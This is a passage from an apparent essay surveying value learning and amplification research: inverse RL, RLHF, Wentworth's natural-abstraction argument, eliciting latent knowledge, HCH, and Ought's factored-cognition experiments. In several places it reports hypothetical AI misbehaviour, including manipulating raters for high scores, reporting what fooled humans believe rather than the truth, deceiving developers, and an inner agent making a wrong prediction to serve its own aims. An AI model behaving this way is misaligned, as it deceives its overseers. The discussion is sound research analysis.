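Here $Q_R(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s, if R is their reward function. η measures how reliably they choose the best action. When η is zero they act at random, and when it is large they almost always take the best action. The learner looks for the R that makes the observed actions most likely.

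Assistance games are a more ambitious version of this approach, in which the robot pursues a person's goals without knowing them and keeps learning about them as it acts. The blog essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives the example of a babysitting robot that believes a mother wants it to take her children to the park. When she barricades the door and screams at it, the robot treats this as evidence about her goals and stays at home. Russell's research centre, CHAI, hopes that assistance games could also work for a superintelligence. They are appealing because the machine has a reason to accept correction, since it can learn from the correction what it is trying to achieve.

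Even perfectly rational behaviour doesn't determine the reward completely. Let Φ assign any number to each situation, let s′ be the next situation, and let β be the discount on later rewards. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, the reward functions r and

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

lead to exactly the same behaviour. The new function pays a bonus on arrival in a situation and takes it back on departure. Over the whole future the extra terms cancel, except for one that depends on the starting point, which no choice can affect. This ambiguity is manageable. Economists remove it by fixing the reward of one action in advance, and watching a person in several environments that work differently also helps.

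The theory also now allows for more imperfection in the expert. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only that some reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour. The learned reward then carries over to new environments about as well as the expert does, apart from an error that shrinks with more data. This helps if the goal is to match the expert, but the hope was to do better, and for that the learner needs to know where the expert goes wrong. If people don't make decisions the way the method assumes, it still returns a well-defined reward, but according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), that reward may not be the person's own.

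### Rewards from ratings

Ratings spare people the work of demonstrating a task. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters typically see two outputs, A and B, and pick the better one. A reward model learns a score r for each output, usually on the assumption that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}},$$

and the main model then trains to get high scores. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to areas where people find it hard to write down a reward function. It is by far the most widely used form of value learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists applications in language models, image generation, games and robotics.

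Reward modelling is fully exposed to Goodhart's law without the helpers that recursive reward modelling adds. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of an agent that maximises users' reported satisfaction, which it may do by keeping up false appearances or manipulating users into giving high ratings.

The formula above makes an assumption about how people form preferences. If that assumption is inaccurate, the reward model will be a poor approximation of what they want. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) studied whether one can influence people to state their preferences in the way the formula assumes. That may well improve the fit, but it doesn't correct the mistakes of raters who sincerely prefer the plan with the hidden flaw.

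### What behaviour leaves open

Christiano liked goal inference as a research direction, partly because people could start building such systems right away. To isolate the hardest part, he removed the other difficulties by imagining a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner only has to find some reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano called this the easy goal inference problem and considered it wide open.

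More data can't help, because the table already contains all of it. More accuracy can't help either, because a perfect model of the keeper would also open the gates at eight. To do better, the learner must distinguish the keeper's mistake of opening at eight from the keeper's goal of getting salmon upstream. Christiano therefore called the model of human error "the main affair". A simple model of random slips is good enough for driving from one place to another, but he doubted it would be good enough for designing a city or running a company. He also didn't expect a principled theory of the brain to solve the problem, because the brain most likely optimises something like reproductive success, which isn't what people mean by their values.

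The same objection was behind the 2018 case for amplification over inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning needs a model of human thinking, which Christiano and colleagues called "not identifiable" because nobody ever observes people's true preferences.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned the objection into mathematics. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function R, and a planner p that contains all of the person's rationality and bias. The planner takes in a reward function and produces a policy π, which says what the person does in each situation:

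$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The learner is given the exact policy π and must infer the reward function R. But for any π and any R, some planner maps R to π, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces π. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.

Suppose that Hugh files his tax return late every year and pays a fine. Most people would say that he wants to keep his money and procrastinates. The following accounts fit everything he does equally well:

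- Hugh wants nothing, and this is simply how he behaves.
- Hugh wants to do exactly what he does at each moment, and he is perfectly rational.
- Hugh wants to avoid everything he does, and he unfailingly picks the worst option.
- Hugh's goals are the exact opposite of what people think, and so is his way of pursuing them.

The mistake could be very harmful. Whatever a helper does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the evidence.

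When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists normally choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A short program can construct any of the first three accounts from Hugh's behaviour, so they are about as simple as an account of that behaviour can be. Reversing both the goals and the planner adds very little to the length, so simplicity hardly separates a reward function from its opposite. The ordinary account seems longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want has to specify the size of effects like this one and classify them as biases rather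 than tastes.

The claim that the ordinary account is longer is the weakest part of the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann state it as a conjecture and call their reasons mostly qualitative. Human behaviour is complicated, and the shortest program that generates it might use the person's real goals and habits of thought. The strange accounts of Hugh would then have to contain that program, which would make them slightly longer than the ordinary one. Physics also allows strange accounts, such as a law that merely lists everything that happens, and physicists manage to ignore them. But a physicist can reject a bad theory when it fails to predict the next experiment. All the accounts of Hugh predict the same behaviour in every experiment, so no experiment could show that a learner had chosen the wrong one.

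Armstrong and Mindermann did not conclude that the problem is hopeless. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. A designer has to give the system some of these. One source is behaviour in tasks where the goal is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a model on such tasks to map behaviour directly to rewards. In a game with a cash prize, for instance, the players' goal is known, so their behaviour shows how they fall short of it. The model could then apply what it has learned to tasks where nobody can state the goal, provided that people make similar mistakes in them.

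Labelled examples are another source of evidence about human values. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic case in which a few labels, such as "anchoring is a bias", give a learner a rough enough idea of what a preference is to use everything people have written about one another as evidence about preferences. Without that idea, the learner can treat a psychology paper only as more behaviour to predict ("this human wrote this paper"). In the pessimistic case, a few labels are not enough to separate preferences from biases. Armstrong notes that anchoring is formally very close to a taste, and quite unlike hindsight bias or racial bias. With only a few labels, the learner would classify the labelled cases correctly but misclassify others. A cleverer learner would do no better, because the categories have no clear boundaries.

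Sammy Martin, a commenter, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. A real preference should affect both, while many biases affect them differently. For example, people discount the future more steeply in their actions than in their stated preferences. The comparison could reduce the number of labels a learner needs, although someone would still have to decide whether to trust actions or approval when they conflict.

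### A concept the model already has

Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default*, published the same month as Armstrong's post, describes one way the optimistic case could come true. Wentworth asked whether AI might end up aligned if developers just kept building bigger networks and using whatever methods seemed to work.

Wentworth begins with an imaginary simulation that tracks every molecule in a group of people. It could predict anything they might do, so it contains all the facts about their values. But nobody could use it to make a machine promote those values, because a list of molecules doesn't show which patterns are the values. A designer also needs what Wentworth calls the embedding, which specifies where in the model the values are. He thinks pointing to human values is the hard part, and that learning them takes almost no work beyond learning to predict well.

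All this is also true of trees. A simulation of a forest at the level of molecules has no part labelled "tree". Yet real neural networks trained for prediction often contain a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that becomes active when a tree is present. This happens in networks with different designs and training data, which suggests that the explanation lies partly in trees themselves.

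Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that summarises everything about a thing that matters for predicting what is far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in an oak makes no predictable difference to the next field, because the random motion of the air in between masks any effect. The oak's size and species do help predict how many seedlings will come up there. No real network has room to track every molecule, so a network that predicts well will tend to keep the summary and discard the rest.

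Later work made parts of this precise. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which one agent's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's. Roughly, the concept must account for everything that separate parts of the world have in common, and each part alone must be enough to reveal it. For a leaf and a piece of bark from the same oak, the tree's species comes close to meeting these conditions. A botanist can identify the species from either one, and once she knows it, she can learn little more about the bark from the leaf. The guarantee holds only in principle, since the two agents still have to work out which word goes with which concept.

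Wentworth argues that human values can be part of a natural abstraction even though evolution assembled them from whatever rules of thumb helped our ancestors reproduce. The inside of a tree is just as haphazard, he says, yet "tree" is a natural abstraction. He thinks "human" is one too. A person's values would be part of the information in that concept, much as a branching pattern is part of the information about a tree. In 2020 he estimated a chance of about 70% that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values.

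Researchers might find the embedding of human values by looking inside the network. Wentworth considered this plausible but worried that they wouldn't recognise it, because nobody knows what sort of mathematical object human values are. His main approach relies on training to find the embedding. People label examples of what they want, and a second learner with access to the first model trains on the labels.

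The labels are only a proxy for values, since raters get tired and are misled by appearances, and a learner that modelled the labelling process perfectly would learn these faults too. Wentworth suggests that bad data might help. If the labels are noisy enough to hide the raters' particular faults, the easiest way to predict the labels may be to use the concept of values that the first model already has. The system would then be using real human values as a proxy for the labels.

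He gave this step a 10 to 20% chance, assuming the simple embedding exists. Multiplied by 70%, this gives 7 to 14%. He gave the whole route about a 10% chance in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He expected most training objectives to be so far from human values that even a little data would expose the difference. Developers would have to try many objectives and keep the systems that seemed to behave well. This selects for systems that look good to the developers, and the route has no built-in way to detect deception.

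Wentworth still thought that learning human values from data might have better prospects than HCH. He reasoned that an AI that pursued a basically correct model of human values could design its successor without passing on an error that grows with each generation.

### The label window

Wentworth's labels have to be good enough to show the learner that it should use human values, but too poor to show it how the raters work. He called this a window and warned that it might not exist. In an invented example that makes the idea precise, the learner acts as though it picks the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description of the labels. The total is the number of bits needed to specify the hypothesis plus the number needed to record the labels with its help.

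Suppose that the first model already has a concept of human values, and that 20 bits are enough to point to it. A model of the labelling process, complete with the raters' habits and misjudgements, costs 520 bits, because the learner has to build most of it. Compared with guessing, the values concept saves 0.1 bits on each label. The labelling model saves 0.05 bits more, because it also predicts the raters' consistent mistakes. After n labels, the net savings are

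$$S_{\text{values}} = 0.1n - 20, \qquad S_{\text{labelling}} = 0.15n - 520.$$

The values concept gives a net benefit after 20/0.1 = 200 labels, and the labelling model overtakes it after 500/0.05 = 10,000. The learner therefore settles on human values when it has 1,000 labels, but learns to predict the raters' labels when it has 30,000.

Random noise makes each label less informative. If it cuts both rates to a fifth, the window runs from 1,000 to 50,000 labels, which now includes the developer with 30,000. Consistent mistakes have the opposite effect because they give the labelling model more to predict. If its advantage rises to 0.5 bits per label, it wins after only 1,000 labels. Errors in the data therefore help only when they are random, and the errors that worry people most, such as a preference for persuasive answers, are not.

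The figure of 520 bits may be too high. A model trained on human writing has seen a lot of evidence about how people judge and misjudge things. Suppose it already has a concept of what raters tend to approve of, and 30 bits are enough to point to it. This concept overtakes human values after 10/0.05 = 200 labels, which is exactly when the values concept starts to be worth its bits, so the window disappears. Better prediction makes human values easier to point to, but it also makes the raters easier to model. Real networks don't choose hypotheses by counting bits, so the numbers shouldn't be taken literally, but the competition between the two concepts doesn't depend on them.

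Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, examine this competition using questions of fact. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the camera will show. Its developers train an add-on to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using labels from people who have watched the video. The add-on could learn to translate what the AI's own model contains about the diamond, or it could learn to predict what a person would conclude from the video. If it learned the second, it would report that the diamond was safe whenever a thief had fooled the camera. If the people label every training example correctly, both solutions score the same, and it isn't obvious which one training would find. If they make any mistakes, only the add-on that predicts people's conclusions reproduces them, so it fits the labels better.

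This makes Wentworth's estimate of 10 to 20% look high, at least for labels collected in the ordinary way. His route works only if human values are much easier for the model to learn than the raters' behavior, and if developers stop training before the raters' mistakes add up. Nobody can measure in advance how hard the values or the raters' behavior will be to learn.

### What "human values" names

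Wentworth later said that nearly everyone he had talked to about the essay had missed the distinction between human values and their inputs. He is confident that the inputs are natural abstractions, meaning that people care about things like trees, cars and other people, not quantum fields or random sets of atoms. He is much less confident that the values themselves are a natural abstraction, because they vary between cultures far more than the concept of a tree does.

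This is a much weaker claim than most readers took the essay to make. A model can have excellent concepts of salmon, rivers and electricity bills without a ready-made concept of how much people ought to care about each. The route could still work if values take few bits to build from the concepts the model has. In the invented example, suppose this takes 300 bits instead of 20. The values concept then saves as many bits as it takes to specify after 3,000 labels, and the labelling model overtakes it after 4,400. That leaves a narrow range in which the values concept is ahead, and the range disappears if values take more than about 347 bits.

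In a review posted under *Alignment By Default*, the researcher Steven Byrnes mostly agreed that different learners arrive at similar concepts, though he thinks some concepts are more natural than others. People can form the concept "head or thumb but not any other body part", but they rarely do. If a stranger who shares no language with you points at two power outlets, you assume he means power outlets, not places to keep a screwdriver away from. Labels could pick out human values in the same way if the concept is prominent enough.

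Byrnes objects that "human values" could mean two quite different things. The first is what people use the phrase to mean. A model trained on human language will certainly have that concept, whether or not natural abstraction is right, but Byrnes calls it "a horrific mess" of contradictions and would not want to live under it. He expects that an AI which maximised human values as the average YouTube video uses the words would produce a lot of showy virtue and little real improvement. The second is what an ideal philosopher would arrive at after very long reflection. This is the version worth having, but Byrnes has no idea what it is and says he wouldn't recognise it from ten examples, so it may be impossible to label. He thought 10% was much too high for the whole route, but he was more hopeful about narrower concepts, such as following human norms or trying to do what the programmer wants.

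Yudkowsky doubts that an AI would have the right concept at all. In a reply to Wentworth's 2024 post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he said he wouldn't be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects much larger differences in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is an example, since nothing is easy or hard in itself, and an AI may have nothing like human effort. He considers human values heavily reflective. Another commenter answered that an AI that has to predict people will need the concept, because people act on their values and constantly try to explain them. Knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps a teacher predict students' mistakes, and a notion of what people would want on reflection could similarly help an AI predict their fumbling attempts to say it.

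The commenter seems right about prediction, and language models' skill at predicting human judgements supports the point. But it implies only that the concept is somewhere in the model. Yudkowsky said that more of his disagreement was probably about whether machine learning can reliably point an AI at any target its builders choose. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect it to either, and that his hopes generally lie elsewhere. One example he gave was "retargeting the search", a proposal to find the part of a model that searches for plans and aim it directly at the right concept. So by 2024 he was no longer relying on the labelling step of his own essay, though he still put only a 10 to 20% chance on natural abstraction basically failing.

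### How much the labels still have to do

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who works on the mathematics of learning, restated the essay's argument in a form that doesn't depend on neural networks. A learner sees a long stream of observations and only occasionally gets a label. The number of labels it needs grows with the complexity of the rule behind them. If that rule is simple to state in terms of whatever produces the observations, the learner can use the plentiful observations to work out most of it and save the labels for the rest. In the notation of Kolmogorov complexity, the number of labels depends on

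$$K(\text{values} \mid \text{world model}) \quad \text{rather than on} \quad K(\text{values}).$$

Kosoy was confident that someone could make this rigorous. Her version assumes less than the essay does. It requires only that human values take fewer bits to express with a good world model than without one, which is very likely true. Wentworth agreed with this reading. It justifies the invented example's basic assumption that prediction can make values short to describe, but it doesn't settle whether the description takes 20 bits or 300.

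Kosoy also thought that Wentworth had looked harder for flaws in other methods than in his own. Prediction can reduce the number of labels needed, but never to zero, and the learner still needs a model of how the labels relate to values, which can be wrong in all the usual ways. Wentworth had criticised inverse reinforcement learning because it infers a utility function, a single numerical score for outcomes, which human values probably are not. Kosoy replied that a better version could infer the right kind of object, and that it could share a pretrained model with Wentworth's method. Wentworth accepted this and said he had meant only the versions that assume a utility function. The three forms of value learning are therefore less separate than they look, since any of them could start from a model that already predicts people well.

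Kosoy's most serious worry was that a learner might come to rely on a hypothesis containing an agent with its own aims, which would predict correctly until a wrong prediction served those aims. Wentworth answered that every wrong prediction permanently reduces such a hypothesis's influence, so it would lose out in the long run. Kosoy pointed out that a single wrong prediction might be enough for the agent to achieve its aims if it led to an irreversible act.

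She thinks amplification is easier to defend against this than value learning. A system that learns to answer as H would can stop and ask H whenever its leading hypotheses strongly disagree. Value learning has to go beyond anything H says or does and infer values that nobody can observe directly, and the AI may also be able to manipulate H or its own inputs. The hypothesis that H is only playing a part and really wants something quite alien could correctly predict all of H's behaviour.

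## Whether hard problems can be divided into small pieces

Kosoy's defence of amplification relies on a system that can stop and ask H. That helps only if H can work out the answer, and on the hardest questions H would have to combine the work of copies of H who each see a small part of the problem. If the factored cognition hypothesis is false, HCH could be well-meaning but useless for the tasks people wanted it for.

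### What HCH needs

Ought (2018) described factored cognition as splitting the thinking into small pieces for agents "who don't know the big picture". This is more demanding than ordinary division of labour. An engineer who designs a car's brakes knows she is working on a car and can ask how heavy it will be, whereas the copy of Hugh in HCH who estimates the salmon run may not know that anyone wants to build a dam.

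The turns are short because training requires many examples, and developers can collect many examples of what a person does in ten minutes, or perhaps in a day, but not in a month. So if a problem can be solved only by one person who keeps all the relevant facts in mind for weeks, both HCH and imitative amplification will fail on it.

Any computation can be broken into tiny steps that a person could carry out by following rules, so one version of the hypothesis is true, but it doesn't help. Ought (2018) reported a demonstration by its engineer Derek Elkins, who built a program that asks a person how to handle each step of a task and reuses the replies. Elkins answered questions about how to evaluate two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a notation that can express any computer program. With those answers stored, the program could evaluate every other expression without him. By the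 same logic, a tree of people could run any program, including an advanced AI that none of them understands. HCH's supporters have the harder task of finding a way to split problems so that each person uses their own judgement on something they understand.

Supporters don't need the tree to match a genius, since for safety it may be enough that a large team of non-experts can do what one expert can. The most important question to split is how good an AI's proposed action is. Some decisions split well, and one supporter gave the example of choosing where to live. One copy checks how safe a neighbourhood is, another checks the price per square foot, a third assesses the neighbourhood as a whole, and further copies compare the neighbourhoods in pairs until one is left. The copy who looks up crime figures loses little by not knowing the prices.

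### Inventing calculus in a day

*Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* gives an example much less favourable to amplification. Yudkowsky wrote this critique for the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, and it includes Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. Yudkowsky imagined clever agents who each live for a single day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and can understand algebra by evening. He asked how any number of them would invent Hessian-free optimisation.

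This is a method for training neural networks. Training adjusts a network's parameters θ to reduce an error f(θ). The gradient ∇f gives the slope of the error in every direction, and the Hessian ∇²f describes how those slopes change as the parameters move. A method that uses both can take much better steps, but for a network with a million parameters the Hessian is a table of a trillion numbers. Hessian-free optimisation never writes the table out. It works only with the product of the table and some direction v, which it can get from two gradients a small distance ε apart:

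$$\nabla^2 f(\theta)\,v \approx \frac{\nabla f(\theta + \varepsilon v) - \nabla f(\theta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Yudkowsky admitted that the method had gone out of fashion, but he wanted an idea with no everyday equivalent. People can get a feel for second derivatives by thinking about acceleration, but he doubted that any comparison could convey this method well enough for someone to design with it. Even if a good comparison existed, a person who didn't know calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

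He thought the agents might never succeed, and he wasn't sure that one-day people with an IQ of 90 would ever discover fire or invent the wheel. Or they might succeed the way Elkins's stored answers did, with each agent acting as "an immortal dog that's been trained to operate a Turing machine". In that case, none of them would understand what they were building, so their good intentions couldn't guide it.

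Christiano called the difficulties in the critique legitimate, but he expected that people, even with little time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions we face. To settle the matter, he proposed to "actually run the experiment" on simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky would predict different results. They could not test Hessian-free optimisation because inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time, though it no longer is. Yudkowsky also wrote that a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos could do nice things, so their disagreement was narrower than it sounds and was mostly about what people cannot do if each lives only a short time.

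Rafael Harth, who had suggested training HCHᴾ one level at a time, later offered an account of why a short life might matter so much. People seldom know the right questions at the start. They ask one, learn something from the answer and then ask a better one. Suppose that each answer adds a fraction c to what somebody already understands. After t answers, their understanding has grown by a factor of

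$$(1 + c)^t.$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a copy of Hugh gets ten excellent answers from the tree, and each increases his understanding by 10%. His understanding grows by a factor of $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6. Someone who works alone for years may gain only 0.1% from each question, but if she gets through 10,000 of them, her understanding grows by a factor of $1.001^{10{,}000}$, or about 22,000.

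Harth added that a copy has to put everything he learns into text before another copy can use it. A copy who has spent an hour on a subquestion sends up a paragraph, and whatever he didn't think worth mentioning is lost. Skills that take hundreds of examples to learn never form.

Hugh could ask the tree which question to ask next. Harth doubts this would help, because good questions come out of earlier attempts, so finding the perfect one is about as hard as solving the problem. Harth's formula is a toy model and may underestimate the tree, since an answer that condenses a thousand hours of other people's work could be worth far more than 10%. But the formula does capture one of the tree's limits, which is that extra copies give Hugh better answers without giving him more turns.

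Harth predicted with 85% confidence that Ought would fail to show a tree of people solving something like the hardest exercise in a textbook when none of them knew the material or had more than thirty minutes. He would have said 50 to 60% before he worked through the argument.

### The lawyer and the business owner

In 2022 Wentworth argued against factored cognition by drawing on experience of ordinary workplaces. He warned that he was giving his raw intuitions and that his considered opinions were usually kinder. HCH looked to him like an infinite bureaucracy. Its defenders say that copies of one helpful person would have no office politics. Wentworth replied that most real bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, and their organisations work badly anyway. He blamed a shortage of coordination and of good interfaces, meaning places to divide a job so that people on either side can safely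 ignore most of what happens on the other.

Wentworth's best example is a contract. A business owner knows roughly what she wants but knows no law, and her lawyer doesn't know what she wants. Together they will usually produce a worse contract than an owner who happened to be a lawyer would write alone. Wentworth had seen the same problem with product designers and programmers, and with a well-meaning mortgage salesman and his customer. People have had centuries to solve it and could have made a lot of money by doing so, yet he knows of no good general solution.

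Steven Byrnes made a similar point about engineering. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but in his experience they have to explain things to each other constantly, until they share much of the same understanding of the task. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail. Sometimes the best fix for a problem with a laser is a different algorithm, and sometimes the best fix for a chip is to notice that the customer never needed what the specification asks for. Someone who sees only the laser or only the chip won't find these solutions. The hatchery fish in the dam example are a problem of this kind.

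Wentworth accepts that many things split well, including production lines and competitive markets with interchangeable products. But he argues that an alignment strategy can't be limited to problems that split well. People would have to split the subproblems too, then the subproblems of those, and a single one they can't split may ruin the result.

In the dam tree, 11,111 copies of Hugh above the bottom level each have to divide a question. If 99% of them divide it well, about 111 do it badly. For an even chance that all of them do it well, each would have to succeed about 99.994% of the time. This doesn't prove Wentworth's conclusion, because many bad splits do no harm. If the copy who looks up one year's electricity price does it badly, the advice on the dam will probably be the same. The argument is strongest for problems like Yudkowsky's, where everything depends on one insight, and much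 weaker for decisions that depend on many small considerations.

### What copies change

Wei Dai, who is sceptical of HCH, thought that Wentworth had been too quick to apply lessons about firms to copies of one person. Economists explain the inefficiencies of firms and markets mostly by conflicting interests, and in their models most of the waste would disappear if everyone wanted the same thing. The copies in HCH share values, and their labour is free and unlimited. Dai asked why that would still not be enough.

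Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about twenty people who broadly shared a goal, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. He added that prices carry information as well as incentives. Another participant supported him with an example from a shared house early in the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely but spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. Then they agreed that anyone could do anything, provided they worked out the risk and paid the house a dollar for each "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of infection. The negotiations nearly stopped. They had been difficult because the housemates found it hard to know how much a given risk mattered to everyone else, not because anyone was selfish.

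Dai replied that hard work of this sort need not be a problem for HCH, which has an unlimited number of workers. This seems right for the work itself. But the person at the top still has ten minutes to read ten answers, and neither extra workers nor shared values increase how much one person can hold in mind.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who was more hopeful, thought that copies of a single model have a further advantage over a human organisation, which has to teach every employee its procedures. Developers can work out an elaborate procedure once and every copy will know it, so the copies can coordinate far better on the same budget. Wentworth accepted this point and said that if it was the main reason to expect HCH to beat existing institutions, proposals should make it central and somebody should urgently test it on people.

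Shah noted that after a hundred rounds of amplification, with two subquestions per agent, the system approximates an organisation of $2^{100}$ agents, which might have strategies that no human organisation has. Wentworth was less convinced by the argument from size, observing that real bureaucracies get worse as they grow. He also worried about persuasive messages spreading up the tree.

Another reply was that critics wrongly picture the helpers as novices with ten minutes each. By the fiftieth round of amplification, H's helpers are much more capable than that, so H can give them large questions and doesn't have to break every problem into its smallest pieces.

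This is a good answer to anyone who judges amplification by what ten novices can do in an afternoon, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky, because a model that learns by imitation gets its skills from the groups it imitates. If no tree of one-day people could ever reach Hessian-free optimisation, no round of training would contain an example of it. Distillation makes a deep tree practical to run, but the tree must still be able to solve the problem. A model might go further if it generalises beyond its examples or already has knowledge from other training, as language models do. Then its ability no longer comes from people splitting problems, and the safety argument that relied on this loses its support.

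### Ten minutes each

Ought had already begun the experiments that Christiano wanted. From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran a game there called Relay. Each programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes, left notes in a shared document and code in an editor, and handed over to someone who had seen none of it. The problems came from Project Euler, a website that sets puzzles requiring both mathematics and programming and checks the answers automatically. One of the simpler ones asks how many ways one hundred can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

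In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, put in 48 hours of work and solved four. Only 25 of the problems had a chain of more than five people. The longest chain, on a problem about "pandigital step numbers", had 41 players, who made good progress. But a bug in one line of the code wrongly marked a digit as unavailable, and it was still there when the last player finished. Nobody could find it in ten minutes while also working out what the rest of the program did.

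Other chains went better. On a problem about prize strings, players built quickly on one another's work and reached the right answer. On another problem, the answer was off by one part in a hundred million, which counts as unsolved. One participant remembered opening ten-page documents that had no clear next step and took his whole turn to read. He did best when somebody had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players started to label notes that others could skip, and some spent their whole turn tidying up for the next person.

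The organisers thought Relay was probably less efficient than solo work for inexperienced players on problems like these, but they had made no careful comparison and did not conclude that splitting up work fails. Practised teams might have developed better habits. Ought reported at the time that some players couldn't have solved the problems even alone, which makes it hard to blame the splitting for their failures. The time spent on the problems is another reason for caution. Ought counted 281 turns across the 40 problems, an average of seven per problem, or 70 minutes. Many problems got no more time in total than one person would have wanted.

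Relay's players also had an advantage over HCH's copies, because they could read the original problem. But they worked in a line, so each one inherited the confusion of those before them, whereas a copy in HCH's tree starts with a clean question.

Wentworth gives a harsher account, which he heard from a participant. The shared document was mostly useless and people kept repeating work, until eventually someone would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in one turn. Supposedly it was usually the same person. Wentworth saw this as utter failure, just as experience of real companies would predict, and said that it basically matched the official account. The two accounts agree on the low success rate and the messy notes, but the organisers also describe chains in which the work did accumulate, and they don't mention a lone solver. Wentworth also remembered turns of five minutes, but said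 he wasn't sure. His version may well be true of the problems the participant saw.

Before anybody played, Shah predicted that Relay would take more than 50 times as long as he would on one hard problem, or over 250 hours of work (1,500 turns). On a 45-minute problem, he thought it plausible that the fifth person would read the question, ignore the notes and see the answer. A supporter of factored cognition and its harshest critic therefore expected much the same result, so Relay's results could do little to show which of them was right.

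### Trees of questions

Mosaic, Ought's other web application, came much closer to HCH. A participant saw one question in a small workspace, could send subquestions to other people and never saw the rest of the tree. In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. Six of the sessions used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, usually with 90 seconds per workspace.

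Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so most were unfinished when the sessions ended. Ought was confident that participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice. It called factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" and said the experiments had probably not reached the hard core of the problem. Participants found working under the 90-second limit frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters.

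In March 2019 Ought switched from having people produce answers in pieces to having them judge answers in pieces. *What we do and why* (2019) explains that producing an answer to any task of interesting complexity had needed an extremely large tree of smaller tasks. Judging an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku, and if an expert or a model can already write a good answer, people don't need a tree to produce it.

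In the new game, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer and the other tried to trick the judge with a plausible wrong one. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each question, and a new judge then had to decide in the same way which answer was honest. Nobody could lie about quotations from the review.

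These trees also grew. One took up 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, and after more than two months it still hadn't reached a verdict. Ought reported that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably. It had hoped good strategies would emerge from play, but they hadn't. Even careful participants made mistakes, so every step needed several people and a vote.

The size of these trees is a smaller problem than it seems, because amplification never runs the whole tree. Testing whether answers improve as the tree grows would be more informative. Ought's last published experiment of this kind seems to be the only one that even roughly measured this.

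Ought (2020) used true and false claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews. For each claim, true or false, an expert who had read the review built a supporting argument from subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if every step in its argument passed. There were 2,722 judgements, and 49 arguments had enough ratings to analyse.

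Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With a full argument of subclaims and quotations, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 65% for shorter arguments without subclaims. But the researchers chose the cut-offs afterwards to get a good result. Other reasonable cut-offs gave 59% or 55%, while rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought called the method brittle and couldn't say whether the extra layer of argument had made a real difference.

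Some of the mistakes bear directly on Byrnes's objection. One false claim said that a film was about high-school activists. The quotations in support described "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". Ebert meant immature adults, and a reader of the whole review could tell, for instance because one of them had graduated from college. But the clues were scattered over some 5,000 characters, and no 200-character quotation could correct the impression. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the whole text, then

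$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \quad \text{while} \quad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1.$$

In other cases, a true claim failed because a reviewer had praised a film over a whole paragraph without saying outright that it was good. Ought expected bigger trees to help with such nuances. They might, if somebody thinks to ask how old the characters are, but nothing in the piece the judge saw suggested that question.

The human experiments therefore provide little evidence for or against the hypothesis. They show that splitting up work adds a lot of overhead and that people need practice at it. They couldn't show that splitting fails on hard problems, because they never reached any. Some supporters had expected no more, and thought that trees large enough to be useful would need software to store and reuse common ways of splitting a question. That position is fair, but it means amplification could work even if no group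 of people ever demonstrates it, and Wentworth would ask what evidence could then count against it. He thinks everyday experience of companies already provides far more evidence than any experiment could.

### Models as the workers

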